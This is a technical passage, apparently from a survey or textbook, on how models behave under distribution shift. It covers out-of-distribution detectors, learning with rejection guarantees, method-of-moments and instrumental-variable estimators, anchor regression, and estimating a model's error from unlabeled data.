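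A generative model estimates p(x), the probability of an input under the old distribution. The best detector also needs the input's probability under the new distribution, because it ranks inputs by the ratio of the two. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar inputs from N(0,1) and unfamiliar ones from N(2,1). The exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose bell curve lies far to the left, gives 0.92 because it rates inputs as more unfamiliar the further right they are. If the unfamiliar inputs were centered on −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The best detector therefore depends on which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and nobody knows that beforehand. In their image experiments, better generative models were not consistently better detectors, and a modern diffusion model failed badly.

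### Do alarms track harm?

The best argument for these detectors is that they do not need to recognize every unfamiliar input. Users mainly want to know whether the predictions have become worse, and low confidence can be good evidence of that even when it is poor evidence that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues themselves accept that training on many classes generally improves detection.

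Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest support in *When to Trust a PFN*. They studied tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic datasets and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. They collected 14 shifts and counted as harmful the seven that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Each detector received batches of 128 unlabeled inputs. The table shows their average results for the seven harmful shifts and for the other seven.

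| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD two-sample test | 94% | 83% |
| Mahalanobis score | 64% | 87% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method, TabICL model | 95% | 43% |
| Nguyen and colleagues' method, TabPFN model | 77% | 53% |

The MMD test detected most harmful shifts because it raised an alarm at almost any shift. On one dataset, it raised an alarm every time even though the shift had made the model 9.4 points more accurate. Softmax confidence detected just as many harmful shifts with fewer false alarms. This supports the defenders, but only for batches of inputs. A small drop in confidence can be clear over 128 inputs but is weak evidence about any one of them, and there would be no drop if the model confidently labeled dogs as cats.

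Nguyen and colleagues' own method briefly retrains the model's last layers to stay accurate on some labeled familiar examples while contradicting its earlier predictions on the new batch. If the batch resembles the training data, these goals conflict, and the loss on the labeled examples stays high. If it doesn't, the model can change its predictions on the batch without losing accuracy on the labeled examples. The method therefore flags the batch as unfamiliar when the loss on the labeled examples is unusually low.

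If the inputs have not changed, the false-alarm rate is at most about 7% with their settings, provided the developer fixes those settings in advance. For the main results, however, they chose the learning rate using known shifted data, though a fixed rate gave similar detection on average. Their detection theorem covers only extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. They also show that harmless shifts can still cause false alarms, because the signal responds to changes everywhere, while a shift lowers accuracy only if it moves inputs into regions where the model makes mistakes.

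### Rejecting points with a guarantee

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that rejects an input when the training data do not determine its label, without trying to identify which distribution the input comes from. Suppose a disease is present whenever a blood marker exceeds some unknown threshold. In training, every patient below 3 was healthy, every patient above 5 was ill, and nobody fell in between, so any threshold from 3 to 5 fits the data. If many new patients fall in the gap, the method rejects them and makes predictions for the rest.

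Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labeled data.
2. Search the model family for another classifier that agrees with h on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the accepted test inputs.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat until there is no such classifier.

This works because the true labeling rule is in the family and agrees with h on the training data. If h were wrong about many accepted test inputs, the true rule would be one of the classifiers the search looks for, so the search would not have stopped. The unlabeled test inputs are essential because inputs that h gets wrong could be very rare in training but make up most of the test set.

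Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. A PQ learner guarantees, with high probability, that

share of p0 inputs rejected + share of p* inputs accepted and misclassified ≤ ε

for any pair of input distributions. The value of ε shrinks like √(d/n), apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the sample size and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Without a shift, the rate is d/n. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, these are about 0.01 and 0.0001, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable.

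The guarantee does not limit how many test inputs the learner rejects. If p0 and p* do not overlap, the learner may reject all of them. The guarantee also assumes that the labeling rule is in the family and does not change, so it protects against unfamiliar inputs but not concept shift. If the best rule in the family has an error of up to η on both distributions, no method can guarantee better than the order of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%.

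Others have built practical monitors on this idea. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test inspired mainly by Rejectron, and Nguyen and colleagues' method continues that line of work.

### Rejecting a whole test set

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best classifier in the family for any labeled dataset, and this is computationally intractable even for some very simple families. The 2023 paper by Klivans and colleagues therefore sets an easier-looking task, testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. A TDS learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

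- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error on p* is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that rejects everything. It does not prevent false alarms when the inputs have changed harmlessly.

One of their algorithms compares moments, which are averages of products of input variables such as x₁² or x₁x₂. If the training and test moments match for all products up to a certain degree, the algorithm fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching moments ensure that its average is nearly the same on both distributions, and the training error carries over to the test distribution. Comparing whole distributions would take exponential resources, which the algorithm avoids by checking only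 the properties that matter for the chosen family.

Another algorithm finds the region where classifiers consistent with the training data disagree, and accepts if few test inputs fall there. Klivans and colleagues combine the two ideas into a fairly efficient algorithm for halfspaces (classifiers with a flat boundary) when the training inputs follow a standard bell curve. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to regression with neural networks. The method needs no assumptions about the test inputs, but the training inputs must be well behaved, for example bounded. The fastest algorithms are for networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the large networks in current use.

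### The two tasks are equally hard

When learners must work for every training distribution, any efficient TDS learner, which can reject a whole test set, can be used to build an efficient PQ learner, which decides which inputs to reject. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, even though rejecting a whole test set seems much easier. The converse was already known, since a TDS learner can run a PQ learner and reject the test set if the PQ learner rejects too many of its inputs.

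The new proof first runs the TDS learner. If the learner accepts, its classifier is good on p*, and no input needs to be rejected. If it tends to reject, its output distinguishes a set of m test inputs from a set of m training inputs. The proof then replaces the training inputs with test inputs one at a time. If the chance of acceptance falls by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements, at least one replacement must lower it by half a point or more. That replacement gives a rule for telling a single test input from a single training input slightly better than guessing.

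The proof then combines many such weak rules to divide the input space into regions, and stops dividing a region in any of three cases. If the TDS learner accepts there, its classifier provides the labels. If nearly all the inputs there come from p*, the PQ learner rejects them, which means rejecting almost no inputs from p0. If nearly all come from p0, the PQ learner can assign any label, because few test inputs fall there.

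Earlier work had shown that PQ learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning logical formulas made of ORs of ANDs, a long-standing open problem. The new result extends this to TDS learning of halfspaces, even if no input lies close to the boundary. The efficient algorithms from 2023 therefore depend on their assumptions about the training inputs.

Klivans and colleagues also show that a learner can avoid this obstacle if, before the test set arrives, it can ask for the labels of inputs it chooses. Suppose a vector w of length 1 defines the true boundary, so that an input x of length 1 has the label sign(w·x). If the learner asks for the labels of many random points, the average of the positive ones points in the direction of w. An estimate within 0.1 of w then gives the correct label to every input whose dot product with the estimate is at least 0.2 away from zero. If too few inputs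 are that far from the boundary, the algorithm transforms the data to spread them out, labels those it can, and repeats with the rest. In practice, an expert may be unable to label the chosen inputs, since an artificial X-ray, for example, may have no correct diagnosis.

All these guarantees weaken when no classifier in the family is perfect. They then depend on λ, the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in the family achieves. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, improves the part that does not depend on λ. His benchmark for a classifier h is

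M(h) = largest value, over all f in the family, of (share of test inputs where h and f disagree − training error of f)

The developer can estimate M(h) without test labels, and the test error of h is at most M(h) + λ. To see why, let f be the classifier whose training and test errors add up to λ. Whenever h is wrong about a test input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too. The rate of disagreement on test inputs is at most M(h) plus f's training error, so adding f's test error bounds the test error of h by M(h) + λ.

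The standard bound adds three terms: the best training error in the family, λ, and a measure of how much the inputs have changed. If these are 5%, 10% and 2%, the bound is 17%, and Stavropoulos' method removes the 5%. But the developer still cannot observe λ. If physicians adopt a new diagnostic criterion while the X-rays look the same, M(h) does not change, and only λ can reflect the extra errors.

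### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to an unfamiliar input is to abstain and pass the case to a person. If a wrong diagnosis costs 20 times as much as a radiologist's review, the clinic should refer every patient whose chance of a wrong diagnosis exceeds 5%. This rule depends on calibration, which is least reliable under shift, so the clinic will accept some predictions that are confident but wrong. It can catch some of these by also reviewing a random sample of accepted cases. If 10% of accepted predictions are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is only 39%.

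Reviewing rejected inputs can be useful even when the system has to decide at once. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a website could run its detector for offensive images daily and have people inspect the rejected images later. A group of unusual lung scans could also reveal a new disease in hindsight. The researchers warn against abstaining when the rejected inputs would come mostly from one group of people. Commercial programs that classified gender from photographs were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, and rejecting those faces would also have been unequal treatment. In such cases, the researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

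More information, such as a second test for a patient with an ambiguous X-ray, can also resolve a single case. For a whole population, a few hundred new labels show whether accuracy has fallen and help to retrain the model. Automatic adaptation without labels is riskier. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN designed for drifting data, every harmful shift remained harmful, and the model became measurably worse on three datasets.

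A system that cannot wait for a person or for more data needs a fallback policy that is safe without the model's predictions and suits the unfamiliar situation. For example, a driverless car that stops whenever it meets something new is safe in a parking lot but dangerous on a freeway. A hospital that switches off its X-ray software can have radiologists read every image if it still employs enough radiologists.

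## What can be learned from a partly specified model?

Because a wrong model is hard to detect, it can be safer to assume less in the first place. Linear regression with unspecified noise is the simplest example:

y = w·x + v, where v averages zero at every x

Here w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its coefficient, and v is the noise. The noise can be skewed, and its spread can depend on x.

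### A linear mean with unknown noise

Since v averages zero at every x, the product of x and v also averages zero. Writing v as y − w·x gives a moment condition:

average of x(y − w·x) = 0

This is one equation for each input, and the solution is

w = (average of xxᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of xy)

The solution is unique, and unlimited data would identify w, unless one input is an exact linear combination of the others. With finite data, the developer uses sample averages instead, which gives ordinary least squares.

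Suppose a hospital predicts the cost of a stay from its length. Nine in ten patients cost $1,000 a day and the rest cost $11,000 a day, but nobody knows in advance which patients will be expensive. Least squares converges to the average slope, $2,000 a day. A developer who specifies the noise fully, but wrongly, may get a different answer. Maximum likelihood with Laplace noise, which is symmetric and has heavier tails than a bell curve, fits the median and gives $1,000 a day.

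Now suppose that p(x) changes because stays become longer. The squared error of any other coefficients b on the new distribution is

average of (y − b·x)² = average of v² + average of ((w − b)·x)²

There is no cross term because v averages zero at every x. The first term on the right does not depend on b, and the second is zero when b = w, so w is optimal for every p(x). This argument relies on a weaker assumption than covariate shift, because only the average of y at each x has to stay the same. If one patient in five now cost $6,000 a day and the others still cost $1,000, p(y|x) would change, but $2,000 a day would remain the best prediction.

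The model still assumes that the mean is linear, and the moment condition cannot be used to check this, because least squares satisfies it on the training data whatever the true relation is. For example, the line fitted to y = x² on [0,1] leaves errors that average zero and are uncorrelated with x. But the errors are positive near 0 and 1 and negative in between, so they do not average zero at every x. Also, because the model does not specify the noise distribution, the hospital can predict the average cost of a ten-day stay but not the chance that one will cost over $50,000.

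### The method of moments

Hansen (1982), in *Large Sample Properties of Generalized Method of Moments Estimators*, extended this approach to any model that implies moment conditions, including nonlinear ones. Suppose there are r conditions and q unknown parameters β, with r at least as large as q. Let g(β) be the list of sample averages that should be zero at the true parameters. The estimator chooses β to minimize

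g(β)ᵀ W g(β)

where the matrix W determines how much each condition counts. The estimate converges to the true parameters if they are the only ones that satisfy the conditions in unlimited data, along with some technical requirements. The observations can be correlated over time. The most precise choice of W is the inverse of the conditions' covariance matrix, which the developer can estimate from a first, rougher fit.

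For example, a laboratory measures the temperature m of a water bath with two thermometers. Their errors are independent and average zero, with variances of 1 and 4. Each thermometer gives the condition that its reading minus m averages zero. Weighting a pair of readings equally gives an estimate of m with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better thermometer alone. The best weights are 0.8 for the better thermometer and 0.2 for the other, which give a variance of 0.8.

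There are two conditions and only one unknown, so the laboratory can also test the model. Whatever m is, the two average readings should agree. The economist Denis Sargan proposed a test of such surplus conditions in 1958, and Hansen generalized it. With n observations, the test statistic is

J = n g(β)ᵀ S⁻¹ g(β)

calculated at the best-fitting β, where S is the conditions' covariance matrix. If all the conditions hold, J approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − q degrees of freedom. If the two averages differ by 0.6 degrees after 100 pairs of readings, J is 0.6²/0.05 = 7.2. This exceeds 3.84, the usual 5% threshold for one degree of freedom, so the laboratory rejects the model. It still doesn't know which thermometer is wrong.

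If both thermometers read one degree too high, their averages agree and J stays small no matter how many readings the laboratory takes. With only one thermometer there is nothing to test, because some value of m always fits exactly. In general, fitting q parameters uses up q combinations of the conditions, so the test can check only the remaining r − q.

In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Hansen (2013) describes the aim as "doing something without having to do everything." He applied this approach mainly to asset prices. In standard theory, an asset's price equals the average of the product of its future payoff and a discount factor that depends on investors' circumstances. This relation yields moment conditions without a model of the rest of the economy, so mistakes about the rest cannot affect the results.

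Mistakes in the relation itself still matter. Hansen and Kenneth Singleton tested a popular formula that bases the discount factor on how much people consume. It did not fit the data, and the test did not show which formula would be better. Hansen and Ravi Jagannathan later proposed choosing the parameters that make the pricing errors small, for cases where the conditions are only approximately true.

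Machine-learning researchers have also used moment conditions to estimate a model's error without labels, as in Steinhardt and Liang (2016), *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*.

### Instrumental variables

The noise does not average zero at every x if something unobserved affects both x and y. Consider the system

x = z + u

y = x + u

where z and u are independent, average zero and have variance 1. For instance, x could be a person's schooling, y their wage, u an unrecorded talent that raises both, and z how close they grew up to a college. Raising x by 1 without changing u raises y by 1. But least squares gives a slope of 1.5, because people with more schooling also tend to have more talent.

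The variable z can serve as an instrument. It affects x, it is independent of u, and it affects y only through x. These properties give a different moment condition:

average of z(y − bx) = 0

The solution is b = (average of zy)/(average of zx) = 1, the true effect of x. With several instruments, the usual method is two-stage least squares. The developer first predicts x from the instruments by least squares, then regresses y on those predictions.

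The true effect is not the best slope for prediction on the training distribution. For any slope b, the prediction error is y − bx = (1 − b)z + (2 − b)u, so

average squared error = (1 − b)² × variance of z + (2 − b)² × variance of u

This is 0.5 for the least-squares slope and 1 for the instrumental-variables slope. Least squares does better because high values of x are evidence of high values of u, and its slope makes use of this.

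If the variance of z rises to 9, the error of the least-squares slope rises to 2.5, while that of the instrumental-variables slope stays at 1. Most of the variation in x then comes from z, so x is weaker evidence about u, and the best slope falls from 1.5 to 1.1. The relation between x and y therefore changes even though both equations stay the same. Importance weighting cannot correct this. If z and u are normally distributed, the average of y in training is 1.5x at every x, so weighted least squares also converges to 1.5 whatever the weights.

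### Weak instruments and limited information

An instrument is weak if it has little effect on x. Suppose that x = 0.1z + u and the developer has 100 examples. If c is the sample covariance of z and u, the estimated slope is approximately

1 + c/(0.1 + c)

The true covariance is zero, but in a sample of this size c is often as large as 0.1 in either direction. If c = 0.1, the estimated slope is 1.5. If c = −0.08, it is −3. With the original instrument, the denominator would be 1 + c, and the same two values of c would give estimates of about 1.09 and 0.91.

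A common rule of thumb is to trust an instrument if its F-statistic, which measures how well it predicts x, exceeds 10. *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (Londschien, 2025) traces the rule to a 1997 result by Douglas Staiger and James Stock. With one instrument and an expected F-statistic of at least 10, the usual 95% confidence interval contains the true slope at least 85% of the time in large samples. In the weak-instrument example, the expected F-statistic is about 2, and reaching 10 would take about 900 data points.

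Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin introduced another estimator in 1949, limited-information maximum likelihood (LIML). The information is limited because the developer models only the equation for y and the effect of the instruments on x. A full-information method would also need an equation for every other relation in the system. LIML treats the noise as normally distributed and chooses the slope with the highest likelihood. This turns out to be the slope that minimizes

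(variation in y − bx that the instruments explain) / (variation that they do not explain)

With unlimited data, the ratio in the worked example is (1 − b)²/(2 − b)², which is zero at the true slope of 1. The noise does not have to be normal. Londschien shows that LIML converges to the true slope under much weaker assumptions if the instruments are strong.

With one instrument and one slope, LIML gives the same answer as two-stage least squares. They differ when there are surplus instruments, because the first stage of two-stage least squares can then overfit. With as many instruments as examples, the first stage can reproduce x exactly, which makes the second stage ordinary least squares. LIML counteracts this bias toward the least-squares slope by moving the estimate away from it. But its estimates are sometimes so extreme that their average is undefined. *Distributional robustness of K-class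 estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2020) cites simulations that led other researchers to advise against LIML when instruments are weak and to recommend a modified version by Wayne Fuller.

Adding more weak instruments does not reliably solve the problem either. *GMM with Many Moment Conditions* (Han and Phillips, 2006) shows that when the number of weak moment conditions grows with the sample size, the estimate can converge to the wrong value.

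Londschien illustrates the estimators with David Card's data on 3,010 young American men, where the instruments include living near a college. With work experience held fixed, each additional year of education is estimated to raise wages by about 8% with least squares, 16% with two-stage least squares and 19% with LIML. A measure of the instruments' joint strength is 15.6, below the minimums of 19 to 27 recommended for similar but simpler models, so weak instruments may explain part of these differences.

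Anderson and Rubin also provided a test that remains valid when instruments are weak. For each possible slope b, the developer tests whether the instruments predict y − bx. The slope passes if the test finds no evidence that they do, and the confidence set contains every slope that passes. If the instruments contain little information, the set is very wide, as it should be. But it can be misleadingly narrow if the model is slightly wrong, because fewer slopes pass and the estimate looks more precise. If the model is badly wrong, no slope passes, and the developer can tell from the empty set that there is a problem.

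### Invalid instruments

An instrument is invalid if it affects y other than through x, or if it is related to the hidden cause. For example, people who grow up near a college may also grow up near better-paid jobs. If y = x + 0.5z + u, with x = z + u as before, the instrumental-variables slope converges to 1.5 instead of 1. A weak instrument makes this error larger. If x = 0.1z + u, a direct effect of 0.05 moves the slope to 1.5.

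The test of surplus conditions can sometimes detect this. If only one of two instruments has a direct effect on y, they imply different slopes, and J becomes large with enough data. The test misses the problem if both instruments are biased by the same amount, because they then give the same wrong slope. In Card's data the test does not reject the model (p = 0.12), but the measures of living near a college could all be flawed in the same way, by being related to better-paid jobs. The test also has little power when instruments are weak.

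A newer test by Cyrill Scheidegger and colleagues, which Londschien describes, works even with a single instrument. It relies on the stronger assumption that the noise averages zero at every value of the instruments. The developer trains a flexible model on part of the data to predict the original model's errors from the instruments, then checks whether it can predict them on the rest of the data. In Card's data, the test rejects a version of the original model in which hidden causes do not affect work experience (p = 0.004), but not the version in which they can (p = 0.11).

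Both tests use the training data, so neither can detect a direct effect that appears only after the model is in use.

### Anchor regression

Least squares is best without a shift, and instrumental variables are best if z can shift without limit. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Anchor regression*, covers the cases in between. It uses observed variables called anchors, which influence the system but are not influenced by it. The developer splits the prediction error y − bx into a part that the anchors predict linearly and a remainder, then minimizes

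average of (remainder)² + γ × average of (part the anchors predict)²

In the worked example, z is the anchor and the quantity to minimize is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)². Setting γ = 1 gives the least-squares slope of 1.5. As γ grows, the slope approaches 1, and at γ = 9 it is 1.1.

| Method | Slope | Error in training | Variance of z is 9 | Variance of z is 100 | Variance of u is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
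| Least squares | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 | 2.50 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 | 7.30 |
| Instrumental variables | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.00 |

When the variance of z is 9, no slope does better than anchor regression's 0.90. Instrumental variables do better than anchor regression only if the variance exceeds 19.

The penalty has a precise meaning if the system is linear. Let A be the list of anchors and M the matrix of their direct effects on the inputs, the outcome and any hidden variables. A shift adds a fixed amount to each of these variables, and we can collect the amounts in a vector s. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that anchor regression minimizes the largest squared error over all shifts that satisfy

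ssᵀ ≤ γ M (average of AAᵀ) Mᵀ

where ≤ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalues. With a single anchor, this allows any shift in the direction in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times its typical size. In the example, z can move by up to 3 in either direction, or vary randomly with a variance of up to 9. The equations and the distribution of the other noise must stay the same.

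The guarantee does not cover other shifts, as the last column of the table shows. If the hidden cause u becomes more variable, the true causal effect is the worst of the three slopes, because it leaves out the information x carries about u. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example, in which the anchor acts on the hidden cause and the causal slope does worse than both least squares and anchor regression, whatever the size of the shift. Knowing the true effect of x is therefore not enough for robust prediction, and whether it helps depends on which variables shift.

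For the same reason, an anchor can be useful even if it is an invalid instrument. In the earlier example with a direct effect of 0.5z, a large γ gives a slope of about 1.5, which is a wrong estimate of the effect of x. But the prediction error at that slope is 0.25 however much z varies. Using the true effect, 1, as the slope gives an error of 1.25 in training and 3.25 when the variance of z is 9. The developer can no longer learn the causal effect but still gets robust predictions, provided that z keeps the same direct effect on y.

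A weak anchor gives less protection. If x = 0.1z + u, γ = 9 covers shifts in x only up to 0.3. A much larger γ would cover larger shifts, but it would make the estimate as unstable as an instrumental variables estimate with a weak instrument.

The developer has to choose γ without knowing the future shift. One option is to choose a value that performs well across the anchor values in training. If all the variables have a joint normal distribution, γ = 3.84 minimizes the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across those values. This result does not require a causal model, but it gives no guarantee for anchor values outside the training distribution.

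Jakobsen and Peters show that anchor regression is closely related to k-class estimators, a family that econometricians have used since 1958 and that includes least squares, two-stage least squares and LIML. They also propose PULSE, a method for choosing the penalty from the data. It picks the estimate closest to least squares whose prediction errors are not significantly correlated with the anchors. In their simulations, PULSE did better than other estimators in several settings with weak instruments. But with a valid and sufficiently informative instrument, it converges to the causal effect as the sample grows, even if only small shifts are likely. It is therefore better suited to estimating causal effects than to deciding how much robustness a predictor needs.

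Researchers have since developed neural versions of some of these estimators. These versions relax the assumption of linearity but still need an instrument or anchor that varies in the training data. For example, a hospital that uses the season as its anchor can prepare for stronger seasonal changes, but not for a new scanner whose effects are unlike those of any season.

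## Can a model's error rate be estimated without labels?

Moment conditions can sometimes replace labels when the developer only wants to know how often a model is wrong. In *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010) use the term unsupervised risk estimation for the task of estimating a fixed predictor's risk on p* from unlabeled inputs drawn from p*. The predictor can be a black box, as it would be if several hospitals released diagnostic software but kept the patient records used to develop it private.

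A model's error rate can be estimated without labels even when accurate prediction is not feasible, because the error rate is a single average, while prediction requires an answer for every input. Suppose a clinic knows that 25% of its patients have an illness, and that a predictor has the same accuracy a on ill and healthy patients. The predictor then flags a fraction 0.25a + 0.75(1 − a) of all patients as ill. If it flags 35%, a must be 0.8, although the clinic still does not know which patients the predictor got wrong. Donmez and colleagues ran a simulation with the same class frequencies and a true accuracy of 0.75. The estimated accuracy was 0.66 with 100 unlabeled examples, 0.81 with 250 and 0.77 with 500.

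The calculation would fail if half the patients were ill, because the predictor would then flag half of all patients whatever its accuracy. It also fails if accuracy differs between the classes, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Donmez and colleagues solve the second problem by using a second population. If a test flags 27% of patients where prevalence is 10% and 55% where it is 50%, only a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 fit both figures. This method reverses the earlier label-shift calculation and, like that calculation, assumes that the illness looks the same in both places.

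### Three classifiers with independent errors

With three classifiers, the developer can use the rates at which they agree. Suppose there are two equally common classes, each classifier is equally accurate on both, and the classifiers' errors are independent given the true label. Classifiers 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement of 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives a simple product:

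2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Write b for 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. If classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24

b₁² = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃)/(b₂b₃) = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64

So the positive root gives b₁ = 0.8, b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4, and the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The negative root gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce the same agreement. The developer therefore has to assume that the classifiers do better than guessing.

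The formula still works for very weak classifiers. If all three have an accuracy of 0.55, their majority vote is right only 57% of the time, but a million unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate each accuracy with a standard error of about half a percentage point. This is consistent with the result of Garg and colleagues that measuring accuracy is as hard as finding the best predictor, because their result is about arbitrary classifiers, and here the developer has made a strong assumption about three particular ones.

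Now suppose the three classifiers are copies of one classifier with an accuracy of 60%. They always agree, so every product is 1 and the formula gives each an accuracy of 100%.

Partial overlap causes a smaller error in the same direction. If each classifier is wrong on 20% of inputs and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then b² is estimated as 0.36 + 0.64ρ instead of 0.36. The estimated error rate is 14% at ρ = 0.25 and 9% at ρ = 0.5. Errors can be correlated even if the classifiers have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose every classifier is right on the easy half of the inputs and, independently of the others, wrong on 40% of the hard half. Each then has an error rate of 20%, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.25.

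In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derive the three-classifier formula and then try to relax the independence assumption. The unknowns become each classifier's error rate and how often each group of classifiers is wrong together. Three classifiers have seven of these unknowns but only four agreement rates, so many solutions fit. They choose the solution in which the errors are closest to independent. On two real datasets, their estimates were within a few percentage points of the true values. One dataset came from a system that sorts noun phrases into categories, where one classifier used spelling (a name ending in "burgh" may be a city) and another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Classifiers that use such different clues are less likely to make the same errors. The method does not help with the three copies, because the solution closest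 to independence is still that all of them are perfect.

### Steinhardt and Liang's method

Most work of this kind measured only whether predictions were right or wrong. Steinhardt and Liang wanted to estimate losses that depend on a model's probabilities, such as log loss. Fully describing how those probabilities vary would take infinitely many parameters, and a simpler description might be wrong, so they used the method of moments and modeled only the independence. Their procedure has five steps.

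1. Split each input into three parts, or views, that are independent given the true label. For a patient, these might be an X-ray, a blood test and a list of symptoms. This is the three-view assumption, and it has to hold under p*. The loss also has to split up, as

   loss = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

   where each f is the score that one view gives to label y. Log loss has this form if a separate network scores each view and the model adds the scores before converting them to probabilities.

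2. For each view v, define a conditional risk matrix M_v. Its entry (i, j) is the average score that the view gives to label i when the true label is j. If π_j is the frequency of class j, then

   risk = average of A(x) − sum over j of π_j [M₁(j,j) + M₂(j,j) + M₃(j,j)]

   The average of A(x) requires no labels, so only the matrices and the class frequencies are unknown.

3. Write down the moment equations. Given the true label, the average of a product of independent scores is the product of their averages. Averaging over the classes gives

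   average of f₁(x₁,i) f₂(x₂,j) f₃(x₃,l) = sum over classes c of π_c M₁(i,c) M₂(j,c) M₃(l,c)

   for all labels i, j and l. The developer can estimate the left side from unlabeled data. There are similar equations for single views and for pairs.

4. Solve the equations by tensor decomposition. With k classes, the left side is a k × k × k table of numbers. The decomposition splits it into k simpler tables, one for each class. Pairs of views would not be enough, because a two-way table can be split in many ways. With three views the solution is unique except for the order of the classes, provided the matrices are invertible.

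5. Match the classes to their labels. If the meanings of "0" and "1" were swapped in the test data, the unlabeled inputs would look the same, so the equations cannot determine which class is which. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching with the lowest risk. They call the result the optimistic risk, and it equals the true risk if the model's scores at least favor the right labels on average.

To estimate the matrices and class frequencies to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs a number of unlabeled examples equal to

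(a polynomial in k, 1/π_min, 1/λ and τ) × log(2/δ)/ε²

where π_min is the frequency of the rarest class and τ measures the typical size of the scores. The quantity λ is the smallest singular value of the three matrices, which measures how well the least informative view separates the classes. For the two-class classifiers above it is the smallest value of 2a − 1, so if one of them only guesses, λ is zero and no amount of data is enough. The number of input variables does not appear in the formula. Using the same equations to retrain a model without labels typically takes about d times as much data, where d is the number of parameters.

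The theorem relies on the three-view assumption. It does not require the model to be well-specified, p* to resemble p0, or p(y|x) to stay the same. Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits modified to satisfy that assumption. For each image, they picked a digit, drew three random pictures of it, and took every third pixel from each picture. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images and estimated its risk on 10,000 unlabeled ones whose brightness they had changed by an amount that depended on the distance from the center. The estimates were accurate at every level of distortion. Retraining on the unlabeled images did worse than keeping the original model when the distortion was small, but with larger distortions it came close to a model trained on labeled test data.

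The experiment therefore shows that the equations can be solved with a realistic amount of data, but not that real data satisfy them. In an ordinary picture, a slanted 4 is slanted in all three sets of pixels, so these views are not independent given the digit. Steinhardt and Liang's method can allow for this if the views are independent given a finer category, such as the style of the 4, and the scores are informative enough to separate the styles. They left open whether the risk can still be estimated when the views are not completely independent.

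### Estimates for neural networks

Few neural networks have three independent views, so most practical methods use a network's own confidence. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 95% average confidence on held-out data from p0, and 85% average confidence on new data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to estimate the error rate on the new data from such figures.

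Average confidence uses the 85% as the estimate of accuracy, which is right if the network is calibrated on p*. Difference of confidence subtracts the 10-point drop in confidence from the known accuracy of 90% and gives 80%, which is right if the network is still overconfident by 5 points. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, sets a threshold that 90% of the held-out predictions exceed, to match the held-out accuracy. If the threshold is 0.7 and 75% of the new predictions exceed it, the estimate is 75%. On the held-out data, there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as right ones below it, and the estimate is right if this is also true on p*.

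Another approach trains several networks from different random starting points and measures how often they disagree. Suppose 80% of the networks label a picture "cat" and 20% label it "dog", and 80% of such pictures are cats. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate if the ensemble is calibrated on p*. Other agreement methods rely on the relation between accuracy in and out of distribution found in many models.

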